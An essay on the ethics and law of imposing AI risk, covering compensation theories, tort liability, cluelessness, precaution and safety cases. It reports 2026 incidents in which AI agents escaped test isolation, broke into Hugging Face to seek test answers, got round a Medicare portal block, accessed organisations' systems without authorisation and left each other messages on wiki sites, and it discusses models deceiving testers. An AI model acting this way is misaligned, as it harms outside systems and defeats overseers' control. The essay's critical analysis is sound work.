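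The argument for speed would also weaken if people could live longer some other way. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most of us could expect to be alive to see it. He allows that specialised AI could produce such a breakthrough, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. That likelihood matters to each person at risk, because she can reasonably reject a dangerous route to a cure if a safer one would be fast enough.

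Finally, Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lengthen everyone's life. But many people now die of diseases that doctors in richer countries can easily cure, so a treatment can exist without reaching the poor. A market trader in Lagos would bear the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco. On Hansson's criterion, a laboratory could not justify that risk to her by saying that she might live for 1,400 years, unless arrangements gave her a real claim to the treatment.

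## Duties of care, warning and compensation

A laboratory that can justify a risk to everyone exposed to it still has duties to them. A driver has a right to be on the road, but she has to keep her brakes in order, sound her horn if the car starts to slide, and pay for a cyclist's bicycle if she hits it. On one common view, which fits ordinary morality and much of accident law, duties like these are most of what we owe one another when it comes to risk. Each of us has a claim that others take reasonable precautions, warn us about dangers we could do something about, and compensate us for the damage they cause. The view avoids the paralysis problem because it doesn't give anyone a claim to be free from every danger that other people create.

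Someone can fulfil one of these duties and fail in another. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has nothing to repair, but she failed in her duty of care to everyone she passed. A careful driver whose tyre bursts may owe an injured cyclist his medical costs, although she did nothing wrong. The duty to repair also raises the difficult question of whether a company may do whatever it likes as long as it pays for the damage afterwards.

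### When payment is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures each person's rights as a line around her that others may cross if she consents. He asks whether they may also cross it without her consent if they compensate her fully, so that she is no worse off than if they had not crossed it.

One problem with letting people cross another person's boundaries without consent, provided they pay compensation, is that they get all the benefit of the exchange. Nozick sees no reason why they should. Suppose a company would pay up to $10,000 to use your private data, and you would sell for anything above $1,000. If you bargained, you would settle on a price somewhere in between. If the company may take the data and compensate you, it pays $1,000 and keeps the gain of $9,000.

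Nozick's second objection to allowing harm in return for compensation is that it would cause fear. Someone whose neighbour slipped, broke his arm and won $2,000 in court may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month, and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month afraid. A system that allowed assaults in return for compensation would frighten people, and those who were never attacked would not be compensated for their fear. Nozick would therefore prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated. This reason for prohibition does not apply to acts that cause no such fear, such as taking someone's car and compensating them for the inconvenience.

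Fear is an unreliable guide to what we should prohibit. Someone subjected to Russian roulette while asleep feels none, and Nozick notes that a low probability may make a fear disappear. He also concedes that if people could get used to living with random attacks, his explanation of prohibition in terms of fear would not be very deep. But he gives a good reason why keeping victims quiet would not prevent fear. People who know that the system permits secret attacks will worry anyway, because they can't estimate their own chances when nobody reports what happens. The same reasoning supports a duty to disclose AI accidents, because if companies may keep them secret, the public can't be reassured by hearing of none.

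Nozick does not want to prohibit every boundary crossing without consent, because sometimes nobody can ask the victim beforehand. A fleet operator can't bargain with the pedestrian its car will hit, since nobody knows who she is. He is inclined to permit an act with compensation if people don't fear it, its benefits are great enough, and reaching an agreement would be impossible or very expensive. He admits that he has no precise principle for deciding when the benefits are great enough.

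For acts that only *might* cross someone's line, he lists three possible policies:

- Forbid the act and punish whoever does it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
- Permit it if the agent compensates the people it actually harms.
- Permit it if the agent compensates everyone it puts at risk, harmed or not.

Paying everyone at risk seems fairest, but calculating and making all the payments would be very cumbersome. Paying only those harmed is more manageable, but people who are killed can't benefit from the money. Nozick suggests that whoever imposes the risk could owe a sum to a victim's estate, and that people could sell their right to this sum while they are alive. If a company owes $10 million for each death and you face a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, an investor might pay you up to $10 for your claim. You would then receive something for bearing the risk, even though no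 payment could compensate you for dying.

All of this assumes the agent can pay. Nozick asks why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom, but he also worries about forbidding harmless people to act just because they are uninsured. As a compromise, he requires those who gain security from a ban to compensate anyone it puts at a disadvantage compared with normal life. If we forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, we may have to help pay for their taxis. We owe nothing to a manufacturer banned from using an especially dangerous process if he can make a living in other ways. A laboratory forbidden to train a larger model is in the manufacturer's position, because it can still sell the models it has.

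### Compensation for the risk itself

McCarthy thinks that many risks are permissible, but that people who impose them owe compensation for the risk, not just for any harm. In *Morality and Risk*, he says that an important way of compensating someone for a risk is to pay her if and only if she is harmed. This works more like free insurance than like the ordinary duty to repair harm. Suppose A's act gives you a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and A guarantees to repay you if you do. The guarantee is worth $10 to you from the start, which equals your average loss from the risk. A has therefore compensated you even if you never lose the money and A never pays.

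Sune Holm objects that this brings paralysis back. If making toast infringes your neighbours' rights, and every infringement creates a duty to compensate, you owe compensation to nearly everyone you go near. A driver who crossed a city would owe thousands of strangers a fraction of a cent each, and paying them would take far longer than the journey. If she has to pay only when she hurts somebody, most of the people whose rights she infringes will receive nothing. Holm compares paying only when harm occurs to wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins.

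McCarthy could reply that these people receive the guarantee of compensation. That seems right when the guarantee is good, but it is worthless if the agent cannot pay or nobody can trace the harm to him, and it is worth little to someone who dies. If people could impose risks only when they could back such a guarantee, the poor could do few everyday things, and even the rich could not fully cover the chance that making toast will kill someone. So Holm's objection succeeds against the idea that compensation makes ordinary risks permissible. It doesn't count against a duty to repair harm that occurs, since few of us would owe anything under that duty on most days.

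### Agents in other people's computers

In 2026, AI agents belonging to two companies got into computer systems unrelated to either company's work. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) says that it meant the agents to stay in an isolated environment, but that they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They copied some private data and code.

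Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

The Australian incident began while an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not during a cyberattack test. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister,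 Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

Anthropic had left out a simple precaution. It told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside partner on the tests. The company says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests would have helped it find the problem sooner.

OpenAI had more warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and getting onto the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cyberattack test and advised that it need not be stopped. In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, the company removed their access and made repairs. It resumed testing on 7 July, and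 agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says that with hindsight some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company failed to act on the signals. This criticism doesn't depend much on hindsight, because when the tests resumed, OpenAI's staff collectively already had evidence that agents could get past the controls. A company can't excuse itself by saying that one department had the evidence while another made the decision, because it is responsible for making sure its departments share information.

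Both companies had a reason to switch off safeguards, since they wanted to find out what the models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them. But both say that the protections around their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. Without those protections, it was more important to check that the test was isolated. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, noted after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A laboratory that skips these checks now can't plausibly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

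### How soon to tell people

The delays between intrusion, discovery and warning varied a good deal.

| | Intrusion | Company identified it | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

Anthropic sent its warnings three days after finding the incidents, though by 30 July it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. But the longer delay was in looking for them. The first intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had found all three incidents by the next day, and a review that quick was worth doing in April. OpenAI, too, connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging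 Face had detected it and announced it publicly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Companies can't warn people about accidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to warn would achieve little unless they also had a duty to look for accidents.

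In the Medicare case, the problem was how slowly OpenAI gave warning once it knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* cites emails, released to the Australian parliament in November, which show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. For at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the weakness, anyone else who found it could have used it too.

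OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but that he now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He was right to change his mind. Early warnings will sometimes be false alarms, but Services Australia would have had to do some checking after a false alarm, and it did not need a complete account of the agent's behaviour to switch off a statistics website. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

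How soon the public should hear is less clear. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's agreement. While a weakness is open, there is good reason to stay silent, because publicity would help attackers find it. Once it is fixed, that reason no longer applies, and other people need the information to judge their own risks. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its own records, and the organisations its models had broken into might still not know.

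### What counts as repair

Afterwards, the companies described offering help rather than money. OpenAI investigated the attack with Hugging Face and admitted the company to a restricted programme that lets defenders use OpenAI's models for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and Kwon apologised to the Australian people. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

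Full compensation in Nozick's sense would also cover the nights Australian analysts spent investigating and whatever Hugging Face lost when outsiders' programs copied its private code. Technical help may be worth more to a victim than money, but the victim should choose. Access to OpenAI's models is an odd form of amends, since OpenAI also benefits when another company relies on them.

These were still harms that a rich company could largely make good. Suppose instead that a laboratory trains a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is

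0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $80 billion

This is $10 for each person alive, which is also the most an investor would pay for your claim under Nozick's scheme. But here the claim is worthless, because if the model kills everyone, no estate or investor will be left to collect the money. McCarthy's guarantee fails for the same reason.

The threat of having to pay compensation also gives the laboratory no financial reason to be careful, because it owes nothing if the model is harmless and nobody can sue if the model kills everyone. Similarly, in a smaller catastrophe, compensation of $10 million per death would come to $1 trillion for a hundred thousand deaths and $10 trillion for a million. A company that can't pay the first amount has no more money to lose from the second.

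### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation. He therefore wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, through tort law, under which people sue others for harming them. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, and the same failing might have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to charge the developer for the catastrophic risk it took.

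Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $2 million of damage to a hospital's computers. The hospital gets its $2 million. If the developer's poor containment also created the one-in-a-million risk to everyone, the court adds punitive damages. In a simple version of the scheme, the developer's expected payments should equal the expected loss:

(expected number of such cases) × (punitive damages per case) = $80 billion

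If we would expect a hundred such cases, the damages in each should be $800 million. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of a single case, the damages would have to be $800 billion, which hardly any company could pay. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him. Insurance helps with Nozick's worry about people who can't pay for the risks they impose, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect a developer's precautions.

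The scheme resembles Nozick's policy of paying for the risk whether or not harm follows. But most of the people at risk get none of the money, so the scheme deters developers without compensating the public. Paying the full $80 billion would not give a laboratory permission to endanger everyone, just as paying a fine in advance would not give a rich man the right to play Russian roulette on his neighbours.

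Weil's proposal depends on a small accident happening first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability is poorly suited to catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by one. He also thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make a leading laboratory pay for the harm its rivals cause in trying to catch up.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. Better containment would have protected the hospital and perhaps everyone else, so the developer in the example should pay the extra damages. If a chatbot libels somebody, the best precaution against libel may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so the developer should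 pay only for the libel.

A more serious difficulty is that the scheme would penalise companies for disclosing incidents. The public knows about the three organisations because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. If each incident could have cost it $800 million in punitive damages, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to look. Weil's scheme therefore needs a legal duty to investigate and report incidents, with penalties for concealment that are harsher than the damages.

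The courts would also have to estimate the probability of the harm. The expected loss is $80 million if the probability is one in a billion, but $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output, if it is 2 per cent. Informed people disagree at least this widely about frontier models, so the damages would depend heavily on which experts a court believed.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost. He has a point about accidents like those of 2026, where the victims are known and the developer understands its own systems better than a regulator does. The case for regulation is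 stronger for extinction risks, because a regulator can forbid a dangerous test before anything goes wrong, whereas a court has to wait for an accident, which may never happen or may happen too late.

### The law so far

American law differs greatly from Weil's proposal. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main shortcomings in current law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and punitive damages are hard to get. Weil says he is highly confident of this description but calls his remedies much more controversial.

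Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks to others even when done carefully. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, must pay for any injuries he causes, whatever precautions he took. Strict liability is close to Nozick's policy of permitting an act if the agent compensates those it harms.

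The difference between negligence and strict liability matters to victims because they can rarely see what precautions a company took. To prove negligence, Hugging Face would want to show that OpenAI had ignored an alarm on 27 June, which outsiders know about because OpenAI published it. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's agents did the damage. But strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they can't charge for all the good they do, so some useful systems might never reach the public. That is a reason to apply it only to the most dangerous systems, as the law already applies it to dynamite.

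The law on warning is also patchy. In September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier that year. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said that more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required the company to disclose such incidents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. But those reports go to a regulator, so a company could meet the deadline without telling the owner of an invaded computer.

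## Harms whose probability or kind is unknown

A court could make a laboratory pay for a one-in-a-million risk only if somebody could show that the risk was about one in a million. Applying a limit on the probability of harm, or comparing each person's prospects, also requires an estimate of the probability. For frontier models, there is no estimate that most informed people accept, and some possible harms may be of kinds nobody has imagined.

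### Size, direction and kind

Suppose an urn contains a hundred balls, each red or black, and you have no idea how many are red. The evidence is compatible with any chance of drawing a red ball from 0 to 100 per cent, though you might call it 50. A duty not to take risks above 1 per cent still makes sense here, but you may be unable to tell whether an act would breach it.

Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper "Cluelessness" distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, as when someone wonders whether crossing the street will eventually cause a typhoon. Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, because we have plenty of evidence but it conflicts and we can't tell how to weigh it. Suppose a laboratory could release a model that finds flaws in software, which defenders could use to repair their systems and attackers could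 use to break in. The laboratory knows something about how quickly companies install repairs and how many criminals could use the model, but more research might strengthen the case on both sides. It doesn't know whether the release would make attacks more or less likely, so it can't tell whether the release would violate a duty not to increase the risk of attacks.

People can also be unaware that a harm is possible. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. They could not have estimated the chance that the gases would damage the ozone layer, because nobody raised that possibility until 1974. Similarly, OpenAI's list of dangers probably didn't include agents taking over a German wiki to leave each other messages. A developer can reserve some probability for "something else", but it can't say how bad that would be or design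 a test for it.

A duty stated in terms of probability is of little use against dangers like these. Other duties still apply, such as watching for unexpected effects, going slowly enough to notice them, and being able to stop. The ozone layer, for example, began to recover after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs. With AI, a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that anyone can download.

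### A limit of 1 per cent

Suppose estimates of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, and the evidence doesn't rule out any of them. A rule against releasing models when that chance is above 1 per cent then doesn't settle whether this one may be released. A permissive version of the rule would allow the release because at least one reasonable estimate is below 1 per cent, while a cautious version would forbid it because at least one is above.

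Averaging the two ends of the range doesn't avoid the choice. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, while the geometric average, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.4 per cent. If the lowest estimate were 0.01 per cent instead, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric average would fall to about 0.45 per cent. The release would then be forbidden under the ordinary average but permissible under the geometric one, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either method.

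Developers benefit from ignorance under the permissive rule, because the less anyone knows about a system, the more likely it is that some reasonable estimate of the risk falls below the limit. Under the cautious rule, a developer has to investigate to bring the highest estimate down, but one overly pessimistic expert could block any project. Both rules should therefore count only estimates that someone can defend from the evidence. The cautious rule seems clearly better for irreparable harms.

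Sometimes every estimate in the range supports the same decision. Suppose that six more months of safety work would halve the risk of killing eight billion people. If releasing the model would end all deaths at once, the delay would cost about 31 million lives, at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. Waiting would then save more lives than it cost only if the initial risk was above

31 million / (0.5 × 8 billion) ≈ 0.78 per cent

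and the range includes figures on both sides of that. But if the model would prevent only one death in ten, waiting is better whenever the risk is above 0.078 per cent, and everyone in the range can agree to wait. A deontologist who thinks it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them would wait at even lower risks.

### What surveys of experts measure

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent of those contacted. It asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the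 first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts and debated them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and months of debate did little to close the gap.

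We cannot check these figures against outcomes, as we can with crash rates or weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days, we can check whether it rained on about 700 of them, but our being alive is compatible with a 5 per cent chance of extinction and with almost any other estimate. The people who answered the survey may have been unusually worried about AI, or unusually interested in defending it. Those who agreed may also have read the same few books, so we cannot treat their answers as independent evidence. The surveys do show that many informed people take the risk seriously, and a laboratory that considers it negligible owes the public an explanation of why they are wrong.

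Much of the disagreement is about the steps of Häggström's argument. He argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, that someone could do this fairly soon, and that the machine may put other goals ahead of our welfare unless developers succeed in giving it goals that suit us. He thinks there is much more room for reasonable debate about when such a machine could be built than about whether it could be.

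Others think discussion of existential risk from AI is too speculative to guide policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. In their view, nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios, only judge how plausible they are, and regulators should attend more to how companies and institutions use AI now. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to treat the risk as zero. People can also test parts of a scenario before the rest of it happens. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. That escape is evidence about whether containment will hold, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

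### The paralysis argument from distant effects

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that cluelessness is a worse problem for deontologists than for consequentialists. It is usually considered a problem for consequentialists, because they count every effect of an act, however remote.

1. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm.
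2. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit.
3. The reasons to provide a benefit yourself are no stronger than the reasons to let it come about.
4. Almost everything you do will cause many harms and benefits that you can't foresee, and together these matter far more than the effects you can foresee.
5. You have no more reason to expect distant harms, or distant benefits, if you act than if you stay still.
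6. So you should do as little as possible.

The second premise explains why you may not drive over someone on a narrow path to reach five drowning people. For the third, they imagine that you have a single vial of medicine, which you could use to save one person or let somebody else use to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, so there is nothing special about doing the good yourself.

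The fourth premise depends on how easily we affect who is born. If you drive to the supermarket for milk, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds could change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That person will delay other people in turn. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures on which an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in every thousand are fatal. Each motorist therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being in a fatal accident, so once your trip has changed the identities of a few hundred motorists, it has probably helped to cause several deaths and prevented about as many.

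Consequentialists can let the two cancel out. But suppose a deontologist gives a death she causes *k* times the weight of a death she allows or a life she saves. If driving leads to *H* distant deaths and *B* lives saved, and staying at home would be followed by the same number of each, then

driving: *B* − *kH*
staying at home: *B* − *H*

Staying at home is better by (*k* − 1)*H*. If *k* is 5 and *H* is 1,000, buying milk would have to be worth 4,000 lives.

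Your trip is nearly certain to kill somebody, so a threshold for small probabilities doesn't help here, though it might with the toaster. Smith's account might do better, since each fatal crash would still need a special explanation.

### Replies to the argument

James Lenman holds that people should ordinarily ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If it means "above a certain probability", then it would be fine to press a button whose probability of killing someone is just below that threshold, even if you learned that it might kill a million people. This refutes a single cut-off, but someone who presses the button has a specific reason to think that pressing it is more dangerous than leaving it alone, while someone going shopping has no such reason to think that going is more dangerous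 than staying home.

Another reply is that distant deaths are the fault of the careless drivers who cause them. One objection to this reply is that an arms dealer ought to refuse to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator will do the killing and could buy the weapons elsewhere. But the dealer knows what the dictator will do with the weapons, while someone who buys milk knows nothing comparable about a driver who won't be born for thirty years.

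The most promising reply is that you can justify your trip to everyone ex ante, because as far as anybody can tell, it is as likely to save any given person as to kill her, so it makes nobody's prospects worse. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a town considering buying an AI-controlled ambulance. When the ambulance can save several patients only by running over a pedestrian, the AI stops it from braking. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, but it still seems wrong to use it.

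It does seem wrong, but the cases differ. When the ambulance's brakes fail to engage, the town's machine drives over a particular woman in the road for the sake of the people inside. Frick's demand that we justify each stage of a plan separately would rule that out. The trip to the supermarket has no later stage at which anyone has to sacrifice a known person. So the ex ante reply still works, at least for people who already accept the ex ante view, but it isn't available to those who judge a risk by what each person ends up with.

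It is also unclear whether you could avoid doing harm by staying still. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen are not sure that their argument requires staying still, but they think whatever it requires would be nearly as unappealing.

Their own solution is to devote your life to improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the expected benefits might be large enough to outweigh the distant harms. This would be extremely demanding, so they conclude that deontologists could no longer criticise consequentialism for demanding too much.

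A laboratory could appeal to this conclusion by saying that its models will benefit people for thousands of years, but it would first have to show that releasing them makes extinction less likely, which its critics dispute. It also cannot excuse itself by saying that everything we do has unforeseeable effects. The unforeseeable effects of buying milk can plausibly be ignored because we have no more reason to fear them than to hope for them. But people have given specific reasons to expect harm from frontier models, so at best the laboratory faces complex cluelessness.

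### Precaution and the risks of inaction

The precautionary principle is meant to guide action when the evidence is incomplete. In the mild version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much precaution to take. A stronger version forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe.

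The standard objection, pressed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that inaction has risks too. If a regulator keeps a drug off the market because it might be dangerous, patients may die for lack of it. Applied to every option, the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. It would likewise forbid both releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe and withholding one that might prevent a pandemic.

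The distinction between doing and allowing harm partly answers this objection, since it favours withholding the model when the dangers on each side are about equal. It is a weaker answer if the danger from withholding is much greater, or if a government has a duty to protect its citizens from both dangers.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applies the precautionary principle only when we have no reliable probabilities, some options could realistically lead to outcomes nobody could accept, and we care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. In those cases, the principle says we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A healthy woman of twenty might think frontier AI meets all three conditions, but a dying man who hopes it will lead to a cure would reject the third, because he cares a great deal about the possible gains.

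People also disagree about which option has the least bad worst outcome. Häggström reports that Aaronson defends his 2 per cent partly by arguing that many other things threaten to destroy us and that AI might save us from them. If extinction is possible either way, the worst outcomes are equally bad and the principle doesn't favour either option. We would then have to judge which danger is more realistic, which requires the probabilities we don't have.

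Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the problem from the other end. As Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes their method, a decision-maker should start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then consider the ways in which we might be saved. They identify four. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If someone does build it, its goals might make it harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. We die only if all four fail. If *s*₁ is the chance that the first saves us, *s*₂ the chance that the second does if the first has failed, and so on, the probability of destruction is

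(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

The result is 0.16 per cent if each chance is 80 per cent, about 6 per cent if each is 50 per cent, and about 41 per cent if each is 20 per cent. The method shows people where they disagree, even though it doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone who argues for a low figure has to say which of the four she is relying on.

The starting assumption also affects which way we err when we overlook a possibility. If we list ways to die and miss some, we will underestimate the danger, whereas missing some ways to survive will make us overestimate it. Overestimating is safer when the mistake could be fatal to everyone. That is a reason to list ways to survive, but not a reason to believe the resulting figure is correct.

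### Safety cases

The cautious rule for ranges puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may go ahead only after showing that even the highest defensible estimate is below the limit, while the permissive rule puts the burden on everyone else. It is fair for the developer to bear it, because the developer knows more about its system than outsiders do, chooses whether to build it and gets most of the profit. Häggström also puts the burden on developers and says that they have so far "utterly failed" to meet it.

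Other industries already use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a nuclear plant has to explain what could go wrong and why the precautions are sufficient, so a list of tests the plant has passed would not be enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so the standard of acceptable risk still has to come from elsewhere.

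OpenAI accepted much of this on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

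OpenAI's guidelines rightly apply to training as well as release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a public product. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) that after a team writes its safety case, someone else must look for flaws in it and write a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. In June, staff looked at an alarm and decided to let the activity continue. The automatic stop might have made a difference then, but only if it also covered alarms that people answer badly.

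The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks these measures would be a great improvement but would still not be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on a list of the remaining risks. This is the problem of unawareness again, because fully addressing every danger on the list may still leave out dangers that nobody thought to include. A safety case can partly allow for these with precautions that work whatever the danger is, such as cutting off internet access or limiting how many copies of a model can run.

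A company that writes its own safety case and has its own executives approve it is judging itself, even if one of those executives has a veto. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The assessors can tell the public whether the evidence supports OpenAI's claims, but as described they can't stop a training run.

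### Tests that a model can see through

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and Häggström's deepest doubt about them is that a model might deceive its testers. Test results are trustworthy only if the model is not both able and inclined to do this, but whether it would mislead people is one of the main things the tests are meant to establish. So the procedure is largely circular and, he says, "strictly speaking, useless". He cites 2024 experiments suggesting that frontier models were already close to being able to deceive testers.

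Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave safely during it. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to almost 6 per cent. If all of the dangerous models detect the test, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A developer who doesn't know how many models detect the test doesn't know which of these figures to use, so a precise pass rate can still leave a wide range of possible risk.

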